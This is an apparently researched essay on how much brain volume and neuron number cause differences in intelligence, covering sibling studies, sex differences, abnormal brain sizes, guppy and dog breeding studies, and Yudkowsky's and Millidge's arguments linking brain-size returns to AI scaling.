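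Elliott and colleagues also could not rule out reverse causation. People with higher ability tend to get more education, which might help the brain grow or protect it from shrinking with age. This is less of a problem for intracranial volume and head circumference, which change little in adulthood, than for the brain tissue the team measured.

### How much of the slope could be causal

The best way to estimate how much of the slope persists within families is to compare the sibling correlation of 0.18 with a correlation for unrelated people. Lee and colleagues corrected for measurement error, so the comparison should use figures from good tests. The sibling correlation is 53% of the 0.34 that Pietschnig and colleagues found for the best tests, 60% of the 0.30 left after an allowance for selective reporting, and 64% of the 0.28 for g in UK Biobank. A reasonable central estimate is therefore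 between half and two thirds.

That range leaves out the sampling error in the sibling study. If the correlation for unrelated people is 0.30 and the sibling correlation is between 0.07 and 0.29, the share could be anything from about a quarter to almost all. The comparison also treats correlations as slopes, which is exact only if siblings resemble each other as much in brain volume as in test scores. For instance, if siblings' volumes correlated at 0.5 and their scores at 0.4, a within-family correlation of 0.18 would correspond to a slope of 0.20.

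A slope of 0.18 equals 2.7 IQ points per standard deviation of brain volume. If every doubling added the same number of points, doubling an average brain would add about 23 points, compared with 38 to 43 using the slope for unrelated people. The widest interval for the sibling correlation gives a range of 9 to 36 points.

Even 23 points may be an overestimate, because the part of the slope that persists within families isn't necessarily causal. Mutations that shrink the brain and also impair it in other ways would produce the same sibling correlation and much the same genetic evidence. No human study has changed only brain size, and even experiments that breed animals for larger brains may change other traits too.

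The genetic evidence also can't isolate total volume as the cause. *Genomic analysis of intracranial and subcortical brain volumes yields polygenic scores*, a study of more than 70,000 people, shows that a variant often affects the volume of only one brain structure, so studying the effects of variants differs from studying brains that are larger throughout. Lee and Morris suggest that the true cause could be the number of neurons in certain critical regions, and that whole-brain volume and cortical surface area may be good proxies for it. If they are right, the returns to extra volume depend on how many neurons come with it.

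## Men, women and the number of neurons

Men's brains are about a tenth larger than women's on average, but men and women get about the same average scores on broad intelligence tests. Researchers usually calculate the slope of test score on brain volume within each sex or after adjusting for sex. If that slope measures the general effect of extra volume, it should also predict the difference between men's and women's average scores. Both averages are well within the normal range of brain sizes, so if the slope mispredicts that difference, extrapolating it to a doubled brain is even riskier.

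### The predicted gap and the observed one

In the UK Biobank sample that Ritchie and colleagues measured, men's average brain volume was 10.6% larger than women's. *Sex Differences in Human Brain Structure at Birth* cites a meta-analysis that found a difference of 10.8% across the lifespan, and *Comparative neuroimaging of sex differences in human and mouse brain anatomy* reports 13.5% for healthy young adults. A randomly chosen man has a larger brain than a randomly chosen woman about 84% of the time.

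Men's brains in UK Biobank are larger than women's by 1.41 standard deviations on average, after adjusting for age and ethnicity. A correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and test scores corresponds to 3.6 IQ points per standard deviation, which would predict that men score 5.1 points higher on average. The correlation of 0.34 for the best tests would predict a gap of 7.2 points, and the sibling correlation of 0.18 would predict 3.8.

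The observed gap is usually smaller, and its direction varies. Cox and colleagues found little or no average difference, but in *Sex differences in brain size and general intelligence (g)*, van der Linden, Dunkel and Madison (2016) found that men in the Human Connectome Project scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on g, or nearly 4 IQ points. On UK Biobank's short reasoning test, men scored 0.18 standard deviations higher, or 2.7 points.

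*Sexual dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence* (Sandu, Waiter and colleagues, 2022) compared young adults from Mysore in India, people from Aberdeen born in the 1950s, and UK Biobank participants. Its data allow a separate prediction of the gap between men's and women's scores in each group, using the average of the men's and women's slopes. A positive gap means that men score higher.

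| Group | People | Men's brains larger by | Predicted gap (IQ points) | Observed gap (IQ points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mysore, ages 20 to 22 | 166 | 12.8% | 5.0 | -2.9 |
| Aberdeen, ages 60 to 66 | 238 | 12.0% | 4.2 | -3.7 |
| UK Biobank, ages 45 to 79 | 6,659 | 10.7% | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The women's leads in Mysore and Aberdeen could be due to chance. But the prediction is off by about 8 points in both places, and chance is unlikely to explain errors that large, even in samples this small. In UK Biobank the prediction is fairly close.

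Ritchie and colleagues got a similar result for the reasoning test with a mediation analysis, in which holding brain volume constant removed more than 82% of the gap between men and women. This doesn't show that volume causes the gap, because the percentage depends on much the same calculation: the slope times the difference in volume, divided by the gap in scores. In Mysore, holding volume constant would widen the gap, and women would outscore men with the same brain volume by about 8 points.

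Some of the variation in the average gap comes from the choice of tests, because men do better on average at mentally rotating shapes and women at verbal fluency. The adults in Aberdeen took tests of memory, vocabulary, verbal fluency, pattern reasoning and speed. Sandu and colleagues' UK Biobank score combined only reasoning, reaction time and memory for matching pairs. Test makers can also drop or balance questions on which one sex does much better, so equal averages can be partly a product of the design. Extracting g instead of adding up the scores doesn't remove the problem, because g still depends on which tests go into it.

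Recruitment also matters, because only about 5% of the people UK Biobank invited took part. Ritchie and colleagues point out that earlier studies of representative samples found no difference in average general ability between men and women. Those studies are a better guide to the average gap than UK Biobank, so the slope probably overpredicts the gap by several points.

### The correlation within each sex

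The prediction assumes that brain volume and test scores are related in the same way in men and women. Cox and colleagues found correlations of 0.26 for women and 0.21 for men, which are not significantly different. The 2015 meta-analysis by Pietschnig and colleagues also found no clear difference, though McDaniel had reported one. Among global brain measures, Cox and colleagues found a significant difference only for the volume of healthy white matter, which correlated with g at 0.24 in women and 0.18 in men.

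Sandu and colleagues found stronger correlations in women than in men in all three groups: 0.29 against 0.15 in Mysore, 0.31 against 0.10 in Aberdeen and 0.19 against 0.15 in UK Biobank. They describe several of these differences as significant, but they used one-sided tests. On the usual two-sided test, only one comparison is significant, and only barely: in Aberdeen, brain volume at about age 60 correlated with scores from age 11 at 0.38 in women and 0.14 in men. The slopes differ more clearly. In UK Biobank, an extra 100 cubic centimeters of brain volume was associated with 3.6 more points in women and 2.5 in men.

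There may therefore be a real difference, but it is too small to match the prediction. With Cox and colleagues' correlations, the men's slope predicts a gap of 4.5 points and the women's slope predicts 5.5.

### Possible explanations

Larger bodies may need larger brains to control muscles and process sensation, and this extra tissue may add nothing to reasoning. Only the volume beyond what the body needs would then count as capacity. When Ritchie and colleagues adjusted for height, the sex difference in brain volume fell from 1.41 to 0.42 standard deviations, which would predict a test score gap of only about 1.5 points. However, sex and height are so closely linked that this adjustment may also remove differences unrelated to body size. Boys' brains are already 6% larger than girls' at birth after controlling for birth weight, according to *Sex Differences in Human Brain Structure at Birth*.

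Evidence from within each sex doesn't support this explanation either. If the extra brain volume that goes with height were useless, comparing people of equal height should remove that variation and make the slope of test scores against volume steeper. In Nave and colleagues' analysis, the slope became slightly shallower, although confounding by upbringing could hide a small increase.

Another possibility is that women's thicker cortex makes up for their smaller brain volume. Ritchie and colleagues found differences averaging 0.22 standard deviations in the regions where women's cortex was thicker, while *Greater male than female variability in regional brain structure across the lifespan* reports no regional difference above 0.12. Given the slope of 0.073 reported earlier for average thickness and g, even the larger difference would correspond to only about a quarter of an IQ point.

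*Brain maps of general cognitive function and spatial correlations* suggests a trade-off between volume and folding, but its maps show generally deeper folds in men. If women's brains were more intricately folded, volume would understate their capacity. Sandu and colleagues measured the complexity of the brain's shape by its fractal dimension, which rises with the amount of fine detail in the folds. In UK Biobank, men's brains were about 0.8 standard deviations more complex. People with more complex brains also tended to score higher, so folding on this measure makes the missing gap between men's and women's test scores harder to explain.

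Tissue proportions explain a little more. In Ritchie and colleagues' data, men have 13.6% more white matter than women but only 7.8% more gray matter. In Nave and colleagues' analysis, the slope for gray matter is about twice the slope for white matter. Counting the two tissues separately lowers the predicted gap on the reasoning test from 3.0 to 2.5 points. Gray matter volume may therefore be a better measure of capacity than total volume, but most of the predicted gap remains.

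Cox and colleagues favor the idea that more specific features of women's brains compensate for the difference in size. If so, extra volume could still raise ability when the rest of the brain stays the same. But an unspecified compensating feature could explain any gap. To offset 5 points, a feature that correlates with scores at 0.20 would have to differ between the sexes by about 1.7 standard deviations, which is more than brain volume does.

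The fine structure of white matter doesn't fit this description. Ritchie and colleagues found that women's nerve fibers spread in more varied directions, by about 0.30 standard deviations, but people with this pattern tended to score lower. They also mention that some brain differences may develop to counteract the effects of sex hormones on behavior, but their data could not test this idea.

A simpler explanation is that brain volume has little or no causal effect on test scores, which would leave no gap to explain. The comparison between men and women is some evidence for this, but they also differ in hormones, upbringing and how others treat them, and any of these could hide an effect of a few points.

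### Counting neurons

Volume could also be a poor measure of capacity because brains of the same size contain different numbers of neurons. A minke whale's brain weighs about five times as much as a harbor porpoise's, but its neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, has slightly fewer neurons (13 billion against 15 billion). These figures come from *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014).

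Researchers can't count neurons in a living brain, but in a dead one they can use stereology to estimate the total from sampled slices. They measure the volume of the cortex, count the neurons inside small boxes of known size at systematically chosen places, and multiply the average density by the volume. They need both the density and the volume. *Total Number Is Important* describes a study of people with schizophrenia that found 40% fewer neurons in one part of the thalamus, although earlier studies had found a normal density there.

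In *Neocortical neuron number in humans*, Pakkenberg and Gundersen (1997) applied stereology to 94 Danish brains. The neocortex contained about 23 billion neurons in men and 19 billion in women, a reported difference of 16%. Individuals ranged from 14.7 to 32.0 billion, so the sexes overlapped considerably. Body size had no independent effect on neuron number. According to Walløe and colleagues, neuronal density did not vary with sex, so men's larger cortex contained proportionally more neurons.

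A newer method, the isotropic fractionator, avoids slices. Researchers dissolve the tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain, stir the liquid so that the nuclei spread evenly, and count those in a few drops under a microscope. An antibody marks the nuclei from neurons. Castro-Fonseca, Morais and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of age and sex on the absolute cell numbers*, used this method on the left half of 43 brains and doubled the counts. They left out the inner part of the temporal lobe.

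Men had 10.3 billion cortical neurons and women 10.0 billion, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although men's brains were 15% heavier. With only 11 women in the sample, the true difference could range from about 0.9 billion more neurons in women to 1.5 billion more in men. This range barely excludes a 16% difference. *Do age and sex impact on the absolute cell numbers* reports that the same laboratory had found 34% more neurons in the inner temporal lobe in men, so including that region might widen the gap slightly.

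The two methods also give totals that differ by a factor of about two, and counts for the whole brain are uncertain too. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) shows that the widely quoted figure of 86 billion neurons comes from four men's brains and is compatible with a true average between 73 and 99 billion. Five elderly women's brains, counted with the same method, gave an average between 61 and 73 billion. Among these five, the brain with the most neurons was the second lightest and the one with the fewest was the second heaviest. Five brains are too few to rule out a moderate positive correlation between brain weight and neuron number.

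### Volume as a stand-in for neuron number

In Castro-Fonseca and colleagues' sample, the number of cortical neurons had a standard deviation of 17% of the mean, about twice the 8.2% for brain volume. If the number of these neurons per cubic centimeter of brain were unrelated to brain size, brain volume would correlate with neuron number at 8.2 ÷ 17, or about 0.48. Counting errors probably inflate the 17%, so the true correlation may be higher. The volume of the cortex alone should predict neuron number better. If volume and density are independent, Walløe and colleagues' figures for the spread of each in each lobe imply a correlation of 0.7 to 0.8 between a lobe's volume and its number of neurons.

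Volume may predict test scores only because it correlates with neuron number, on which ability depends. If so, the correlation between volume and scores equals the correlation between volume and neuron number multiplied by the correlation between neuron number and scores. Dividing a measured correlation of 0.24 between volume and scores by the 0.48 between volume and neuron number would give a correlation of 0.50 between neuron number and scores. Neuron number would then explain 25% of the variance in scores, compared with 6% for volume.

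The returns to doubling would not necessarily be larger. A correlation of 0.50 means 7.5 IQ points for each 17% increase in neurons, or about 30 points per doubling, the same as the logarithmic estimate for volume. Using volume as a proxy understates the gain from extra neurons only if larger brains have fewer neurons per unit of volume. For example, if a 10% larger brain had only about 7.5% more neurons, doubling the neurons would add about 40 points.

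The sex difference in neuron number also raises a difficulty for this argument. If Pakkenberg and Gundersen's counts are right, men have roughly a fifth more cortical neurons than women. Men should then score about 8 points higher at 30 points per doubling, and over 10 points higher at 40. Both gaps are larger than volume predicts and even further from what representative studies find. *Aging and the human neocortex* concludes that the functional relevance of the difference is unknown.

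If Castro-Fonseca and colleagues' counts are right, the difficulty mostly disappears. A 3% difference in neuron number predicts a gap of only about 1.3 points, and men's larger volume would be a misleading sign of greater capacity. Women's frontal lobes also had a higher density of neurons in their sample, and they cite an earlier study that found more densely packed neurons in women and no sex difference in the total. But those results conflict with the larger Danish study, so we can't yet tell from the sex comparison whether neuron number measures capacity better than volume does.

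A direct test would compare neuron counts with the IQs of the same people. *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that nobody seems to have done this. If the correlation is about 0.50, a study of around 30 brains from people who had taken a good intelligence test would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Castro-Fonseca and colleagues counted the neurons in 43 brains, but their published table of donors has no test scores, and the closest measure in it is years of schooling.

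## Abnormal brain sizes and animals bred for larger brains

Few healthy people have a brain more than about 16% larger or smaller than average. To see what bigger differences do, researchers can study people whose brains grew abnormally, or species whose brains vary more. They can also breed animals for brain size and test whether the offspring learn better.

### Very small brains

Doctors diagnose microcephaly when a child's head circumference is more than two standard deviations below the average for the child's age and sex. Beyond three standard deviations it counts as severe, according to *What the fruit fly can tell us about autosomal recessive primary microcephaly*. On a bell curve, about 230 children in 10,000 fall below the two-deviation limit, and some of those just under it simply have small heads. *Microcephaly in Neurometabolic Diseases* gives a frequency of only 2 to 12 per 10,000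 births, so those counts must have used a much stricter limit.

The most informative cases are people with primary microcephaly, which is inherited. *Molecular genetics of human primary microcephaly* defines it by a head size at least four standard deviations below average and intellectual impairment. If brain volume is also four standard deviations below average, the slope of 3.6 IQ points per standard deviation predicts an IQ of about 86, and the slope of 5.1 for the best tests predicts about 80. Intellectual disability usually means an IQ below about 70, so these people do worse than either slope predicts. *Autosomal recessive primary microcephaly (MCPH)* describes their disability as varying in degree but not getting worse over time.

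This form comes closer than any other to a natural experiment on size. *Fetal Brain Development* lists eight genes that can cause it, all of which help brain cells divide. When one of them fails, the fetus produces too few brain cells. Most people with the condition are of normal height and weight, and their brain scans show no other abnormality. If a shortage of cells were their only problem, the returns to size would be much steeper below the normal range than within it.

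That conclusion isn't safe. The shortage mainly affects the cortex, so the brain is not an evenly scaled-down version of a normal one, and a fault in cell division may also change which kinds of cell it contains. The definition also excludes people with equally small heads and normal intelligence, so these patients can't show how often a very small brain works well. Doctors also tend to find microcephaly in children who already have difficulties. According to *International consensus recommendations on the diagnostic work-up for malformations of cortical development*, 15% of children referred for evaluation of developmental disabilities have it.

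Other causes damage the brain more directly, including alcohol, radiation, infections such as rubella and Zika, and many genetic disorders. *Molecular Genetics of Microcephaly Primary Hereditary* puts the number of linked genes at about 800. An infection that kills brain cells may also injure the survivors, so a patient's low score may reflect both the missing tissue and the damage to the rest. According to the consensus recommendations, head size alone therefore cannot predict how a child will develop, and the cause and the appearance of the brain on a scan matter more. Children whose head and body are proportionately small have disabilities less often than children with a small head and a normal-sized body.

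### Very large brains

Megalencephaly is a brain size more than two standard deviations above the average for a person's age. Extra fluid, extra blood or thick bone can also enlarge the head, so a large head alone is not enough for the diagnosis (Ettore Piro, 2016, *72nd Congress of the Italian Society of Pediatrics*).

Many children whose head size is between two and three standard deviations above average develop normally, and up to 60% of them have relatives with the same harmless trait, according to *Diagnostic Approach to Macrocephaly in Children*. Children more than three standard deviations above average typically have intellectual disability or autism. *Fetal magnetic resonance imaging features of syndromic megalencephaly* attributes many of the severe cases to metabolic diseases or to mutations in genes that regulate cell growth.

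For the milder group, the slope of 3.6 points predicts an average IQ of 107 to 111. A finding of "normal development" does not test this prediction, because a doctor looking for delays would not notice an advantage of 7 to 11 points. A better test would be to give full IQ tests to people with the harmless familial type and to their siblings with ordinary-sized heads.

The line predicts above-average scores for the severe group, but their actual scores are below average. But these brains differ from normal brains in more than size. They can be large because the cells are bigger or because there are more glia, the cells that support neurons, and a mutation that disturbs growth may also disturb the wiring. An extremely small or large brain is often a sign that development went wrong.

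### Breeding guppies for brain size

In an experiment published in 2013, Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies, which are small, fast-breeding freshwater fish, for larger or smaller brains relative to body size. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) describe the procedure in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task*. The team started with three separate populations of 75 pairs. Weighing a guppy's brain requires killing the fish, so each pair first produced at least two broods. The team then compared each parent's brain weight with the weight expected for its body length and added up the two parents' deviations. The offspring of the top fifth of pairs founded a large-brained line, and those of the bottom fifth a small-brained one. Repeating this in each population gave three lines of each kind.

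After two generations, the large-brained lines had brains 9% larger for their body size. In humans, a 9% difference in brain volume is slightly more than one standard deviation.

In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) describe how they tested learning in fish. They hung a card with two symbols at one end of a tank and a card with four at the other, and always put food at the end with the same number of symbols. The two large symbols covered the same total area as the four small ones. In the test they used symbols of equal size, left out the food and recorded which end each fish swam to first. Large-brained females chose the correct end more often than small-brained females (p = 0.006). Males showed no such difference.

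Large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring. Later work on the same breeding lines found that small-brained fish grow faster when young. *Large brains, short life*, a study of 60 fish from the fourth generation, links selection for larger brains to a shorter lifespan. These disadvantages may explain why natural selection doesn't keep enlarging brains even where a larger one would help an animal learn.

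The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the test showed better learning. They suggested that small-brained fish might have eaten less during training and so had less chance to connect the symbols with food, or that large-brained fish might have preferred four symbols from the start. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that every fish had eaten every day. In a separate trial with 24 females, they found no significant difference in willingness to eat a new food. They had also tested untrained fish from the same lines and found no significant difference in preference (p = 0.192).

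The reply answers the first objection better than the second. To show that training mattered, the team needed to compare the two differences directly. Finding a significant difference in trained fish and a non-significant one in untrained fish isn't enough, because the gap between the two results could be due to chance.

### Later tests on the same lines

Food may have been a poor reward for males, so in the 2014 study the team had 36 males swim through a maze once a day for two weeks to reach a female. The brains of the large-brained males were 13.8% heavier than those of the small-brained males, after adjusting for body size. Over the last three days, the large-brained males took an average of 47 seconds, compared with 86 for the small-brained males. The two groups did not differ in how quickly they left the starting area, which suggests that they were about equally motivated.

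The maze result is less certain than those averages suggest. Large-brained males started out somewhat slower, though not significantly so, which made their improvement look steeper. When the team left out the first day, the difference in the rate of improvement was no longer significant (p = 0.064).

Reversal learning is a harder test, in which a fish first learns that food is under a disc of one color and then has to learn that it has moved to the other color. *Data from: Brain size affects performance in a reversal-learning test* (2017) reports that large-brained females were no better at learning the first color but did better after the switch. The team concluded that larger brains help most with complex tasks.

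Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020), in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test*, repeated the switch ten times with 96 female fish from the seventh generation. Each fish had 30 trials over five days, then a two-day break before the next switch. By the end of training on the first color, large-brained fish chose correctly 98% of the time and small-brained fish 93%. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a larger brain to show an advantage, so the contrast between simple and complex tasks may partly reflect how easy the first task was.

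Large-brained fish improved faster after a switch. They also made more errors on the first trial after each break, which Boussard and colleagues interpret as a sign of better memory of the previous color, though it could also be a sign of stronger habits. Their overall scores across the ten reversals were not significantly higher.

An animal that works out the rule, which is to switch as soon as the food moves, should relearn faster with each reversal. Both groups of fish got worse instead. On the last day, large-brained fish chose correctly 68% of the time and small-brained fish 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The larger brains made the fish somewhat quicker at the kind of learning they could already do, but didn't give them a new strategy.

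### What changed besides size

Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes in overall number of neurons*, counted the neurons in the brains of fifth-generation females. Large-brained females had 15.4% larger brains and 11.9% more neurons, or about 8% more neurons for a 10% larger brain. The telencephalon, the front part of the fish brain, kept the same share of the total, so selection seems to have enlarged the brain fairly evenly.

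But selection also changed other traits. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* reports changes in the males' sexual traits. *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation* (Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues, 2014) links larger brains to a more "proactive" personality, meaning that the fish adapt to new situations more quickly. *Relative telencephalon size does not affect collective motion in the guppy* also notes a difference in boldness between the lines. A bolder fish might explore a maze more readily and learn it sooner without being better at learning. The males in the maze study didn't differ in how long they hesitated on the first day, but a study of 36 fish could easily have missed a moderate difference.

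Another way to check the role of size is to compare brains and learning in individual fish, as *Brain morphology correlates of learning and cognitive flexibility in a fish species* did with females from different lines, bred for a larger or smaller telencephalon. Seven of the 66 fish jumped out of their tanks, and 59 survived to the end. Whole-brain size did not predict learning, but fish with a relatively large telencephalon did better at reversal learning. This result is a reason not to assume that total size is the cause, but it is only weak evidence against an effect of total size, because a study of 59 fish has less than an even chance of detecting a correlation of 0.24.

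### Dog breeds

Dog brains weigh between about 60 and 150 grams depending on the breed, according to *One Health, Two Species*. The largest are therefore two and a half times the size of the smallest, a far wider range than in healthy people.

The University of Arizona's *Do Bigger Brains Equal Smarter Dogs?* describes a study led by Daniel Horschler of more than 7,000 purebred dogs from 74 breeds. Owners tested their dogs at home by following instructions on a website. The team had no brain scans, so it estimated each breed's average brain weight from its average body weight.

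Dogs of breeds with larger estimated brains did clearly better on two tests. They more often remembered where a person had hidden food one to two and a half minutes earlier, and they waited longer before eating food that their owner had forbidden. Larger breeds were also slightly more likely to follow a pointing arm, but this difference disappeared when the team controlled for training. Six of the ten tests showed no association with size in the main analysis, including one of drawing inferences and one of physical cause and effect.

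Owners of large dogs take them to obedience classes more often, but the associations with memory and self-control remained after the team controlled for training. Body size is harder to rule out as an explanation. The team found the same associations when it repeated the analysis for 27 breeds with brain weights estimated from skull depth, but large dogs also have deep skulls. Breeders have also selected dogs for hunting, herding and companionship, so breeds differ in many inherited traits besides size.

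The results of a second set of tests only partly match those of the first. *Breed differences in social cognition, inhibitory control, and spatial problem-solving ability* reports that breeds differed in self-control but not in short-term memory, based on memory tests of 822 dogs. Border collies and Australian shepherds, which are not giant breeds, were among the best at self-control. The memory analysis looked for any difference between breeds rather than a trend with brain size, so it could have missed a gradual trend.

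Live Science's *Smarter dogs have smaller brains, surprising study reveals* describes another study, which measured 1,682 skulls from 172 breeds. According to Scimex's *Smart dogs, small brains*, highly trainable breeds had the smallest brains relative to body size and toy dogs the largest. This result and Horschler's can both be true, although they seem to conflict. In Horschler's sample, body weight varied about 17-fold between breeds, much more than brain weight does, so a chihuahua has a small brain that is large for its body. The trainability scores also came from a questionnaire about behavior, not from tests of memory or reasoning. Neither result shows that adding tissue to a dog's brain would make it less able.

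### From fish and dogs to people

The guppy experiments are better evidence of cause than any correlation between people. The team chose parents by brain size, not by how well they learned, and raised all the fish in similar tanks. The offspring of large-brained fish therefore can't have learned faster because of environmental differences like those that complicate human studies, such as food, family wealth and schooling. The team also bred three lines of each kind, which makes it less likely that the difference arose by chance in one small population. But the experiments can't rule out that some of the selected genes improve learning in ways other than enlarging the brain, and the human genetic evidence has the same gap.

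Evidence of this kind from mammals is scarce. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, the anthropologist Leslie Aiello was wary of extending the guppy results to other species and wanted similar work on mice. But Boussard and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which mice bred for larger brains did better at reversal learning.

The experiments also can't show how much IQ rises with brain size in people. Time saved in a maze can't be converted into IQ points, and a guppy's brain has about 4.3 million neurons, roughly one twenty-thousandth as many as a human's. Scores on some tests of animal ability may barely depend on brain size. According to *Inhibitory control in teleost fish*, guppies performed about as well as most mammals and birds on a standard test of self-control, and only monkeys and apes did clearly better.

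The breeding experiments also don't test differences in brain size far beyond the human range. The 15% difference between the guppy lines is less than two human standard deviations, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of doubling brain size. Boussard and colleagues suggest that a new learning strategy may require a larger difference in brain size, number of neurons or the size of particular regions than the one between their lines.

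## Yudkowsky and Millidge on why brain size explains so little

The breeding experiments don't show what a much larger brain would gain, but two writers on AI have tried to work it out from existing brains. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), starts from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine cleverer than any person could design still cleverer ones. Whether that process would speed up or die out depends on how much ability each added resource produces, and a larger brain is one such resource. Beren Millidge, in a 2022 post, starts from artificial networks, which have to grow many times larger to become modestly better, and asks why people with brains of similar size differ so much in ability.

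### What evolution implies about returns

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains by Yudkowsky's figure, or three times by Miller and Penke's. Yudkowsky thinks the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size, because most of the difference in ability probably comes from better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly. If a fourfold enlargement were enough to turn the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early human relative, into a human one, human brains would probably have evolved much sooner. The guppy experiments support the premise that selection can change size quickly, since brain size in the two kinds of line differed by 9% after two generations.

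He still draws two conclusions from the fossil record. One is that human intelligence did not require a brain a hundred times larger, even after millions of years of improving algorithms. This counts against the view that every fixed gain in ability requires multiplying the hardware.

The other conclusion is that extra brain tissue must have improved thinking, and better thinking must have led to more descendants. The argument starts from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19%. If extra neurons or extra thinking were worth very little, natural selection would keep the work the same and shrink the brain. But brains grew over the course of human evolution. Economists call a similar pattern the Jevons paradox. More efficient lighting, for example, can raise total spending on light because people buy so much more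 of it.

Besides better algorithms, the growth could be due to a richer diet, which would have made a large brain easier to feed, or fiercer competition, which would have made clever thinking more valuable. Extra tissue must have helped in these cases too, though perhaps only slightly. Yudkowsky accepts that the argument gives almost no information about how much a larger brain gains when its algorithms stay the same.

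The fact that human brains have stopped growing is just as hard to interpret. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people, and some people today have large heads but did not endanger their mothers at birth. Yudkowsky infers that selection for larger brains has not been strong recently. But selection favors traits that lead to more descendants, whether or not they improve thinking. The large-brained guppies had fewer offspring even though the females did better on the number test, so a species' brain can stop growing even when more tissue would still improve its thinking.

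### A brain 25% larger than average

Yudkowsky cites a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and IQ in living people. He declines to infer the returns to size from it, because childhood nutrition or resistance to parasites could affect both. The sibling studies have since weakened that objection but not removed it. He does conclude that a brain 25% larger than average cannot automatically produce superintelligence, an ability far beyond any human's, because people with such brains already exist.

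Brains 25% larger than average are rare but within the human range. If the mean is 1,300 grams, such a brain weighs 1,625 grams. How rare it is depends on the spread of brain sizes, which Miller and Penke put at 8.2% within one sex. *The Developmental Basis of Quantitative Craniofacial Variation in Humans and Mice* gives 10.2% for its human sample. The table adds a middle value of 9% and shows the IQ gain that two of the earlier correlations would predict.

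| Coefficient of variation | Standard deviations above average | People with a brain this large | Gain at r = 0.24 | Gain at r = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2% | 3.0 | 1 in 870 | 11 points | 16 points |
| 9.0% | 2.8 | 1 in 370 | 10 points | 14 points |
| 10.2% | 2.5 | 1 in 140 | 9 points | 13 points |

The middle row uses the correlation of 0.24 that Pietschnig and colleagues estimated. At that correlation, people with such brains would have an average IQ of 110, and about 8.5% of them would score above 130, compared with 2.3% of the general population. The true average may be lower, because a brain this large meets the medical definition of megalencephaly and some of these people have growth disorders.

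The lack of superintelligence among people with these brains is therefore no evidence of weak returns, because the measured slope predicts only about ten extra points. IQ scores also limit how large an effect could appear, because they rank people. If size were the only cause of differences in IQ, someone whose brain was 2.8 standard deviations above average would score 142. One person in 370 would reach that score, because one person in 370 has a brain that large.

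Yudkowsky's observation rules out an abrupt leap in ability within the first 25% of added size, and he claims no more than that. Doubling a brain takes about three successive increases of 25%, and enlarging it tenfold takes about ten, so nearly all of the increase that matters for the AI argument lies beyond the range his observation covers.

### John von Neumann's brain

Yudkowsky's other example is the twentieth-century mathematician John von Neumann, who represents the upper end of human intelligence. The physicist Hans Bethe wondered whether a brain like von Neumann's indicated a species superior to man. Von Neumann's scientific output was far more than twice that of an average person, yet he did not seem to need a brain even twice the average size.

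Suppose von Neumann's ability was one in a million, which corresponds to an IQ of about 171, or 4.75 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.24, the expected brain size of someone at that level is 1.1 standard deviations above average, or about 10% larger. If the correlation were 1, the brain would be 4.75 standard deviations above average, which is still only about 43% larger. We shouldn't expect a doubled brain in either case, so the absence of one doesn't help distinguish a weak effect of size from a strong one. A measurement that put his brain 10% or 43% above average would have been more informative, though still only one case.

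The example does support Yudkowsky's conclusion that other factors can greatly raise scientific productivity without a much larger brain. If size causes the whole association, a brain 10% larger would account for about 4 of von Neumann's 71 points above the average, and other factors would have to account for the remaining 67. But size can also matter even when other causes have a large effect.

Comparing productivity with brain size is also imprecise, because someone who produces twice as much isn't necessarily twice as able. One reply to Millidge's post points out that modest differences in ability can go with very large differences in achievement. For instance, the person who solves a problem first gets the credit, even if the next person was only slightly slower.

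Size and design may also interact. Yudkowsky compares two companies offered an innovation that costs $1 million and improves everything they do by 1%. It is a terrible purchase for a company worth $10 million and an excellent one for a company worth $1 billion. Similarly, a better algorithm may help more in a larger brain, and extra tissue may help more in a brain with better algorithms. If so, there is no single return to size, and the slope among ordinary people could understate what a better-designed mind would gain from extra size. Yudkowsky offers this only as a possibility and writes that size is a kind of investment he knows relatively little about.

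### Millidge's puzzle

Millidge approaches the question through scaling laws, formulas that relate an artificial network's error to its size and the amount of its training data. The error, called the loss, measures how badly the network predicts its data. Size usually means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers roughly analogous to connections between neurons. In most networks researchers have studied, loss falls as a power law, so multiplying the size by a fixed factor cuts the avoidable part of the loss by a fixed percentage.

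That percentage can be small. If, for example, the avoidable loss were inversely proportional to the tenth root of the network's size, doubling the network would cut the loss by 7%, and a tenfold increase would cut it by 21%. An 8.2% increase, the equivalent of one standard deviation of human brain volume, would cut it by only 0.8%.

Millidge says that human brain size naturally varies less than twofold, so if brains follow a similar rule, people should be nearly equal in ability, but they don't appear to be. He argues that people three standard deviations above the average IQ produce most intellectual advances, while those three below it struggle with simple problems. He gives no figures for the first claim, but few people would dispute that the range is wide. He also cites savants, who may calculate or memorize astonishingly well, as a sign that small differences in brain structure can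 have large effects.

The scaling laws predict that small differences in size alone should have small effects, and the human data are consistent with this. Millidge interprets the correlation this way in a footnote. This doesn't explain why people whose brains are the same size differ so much in test scores.

### Four explanations

Millidge offers four answers and is not confident in any of them.

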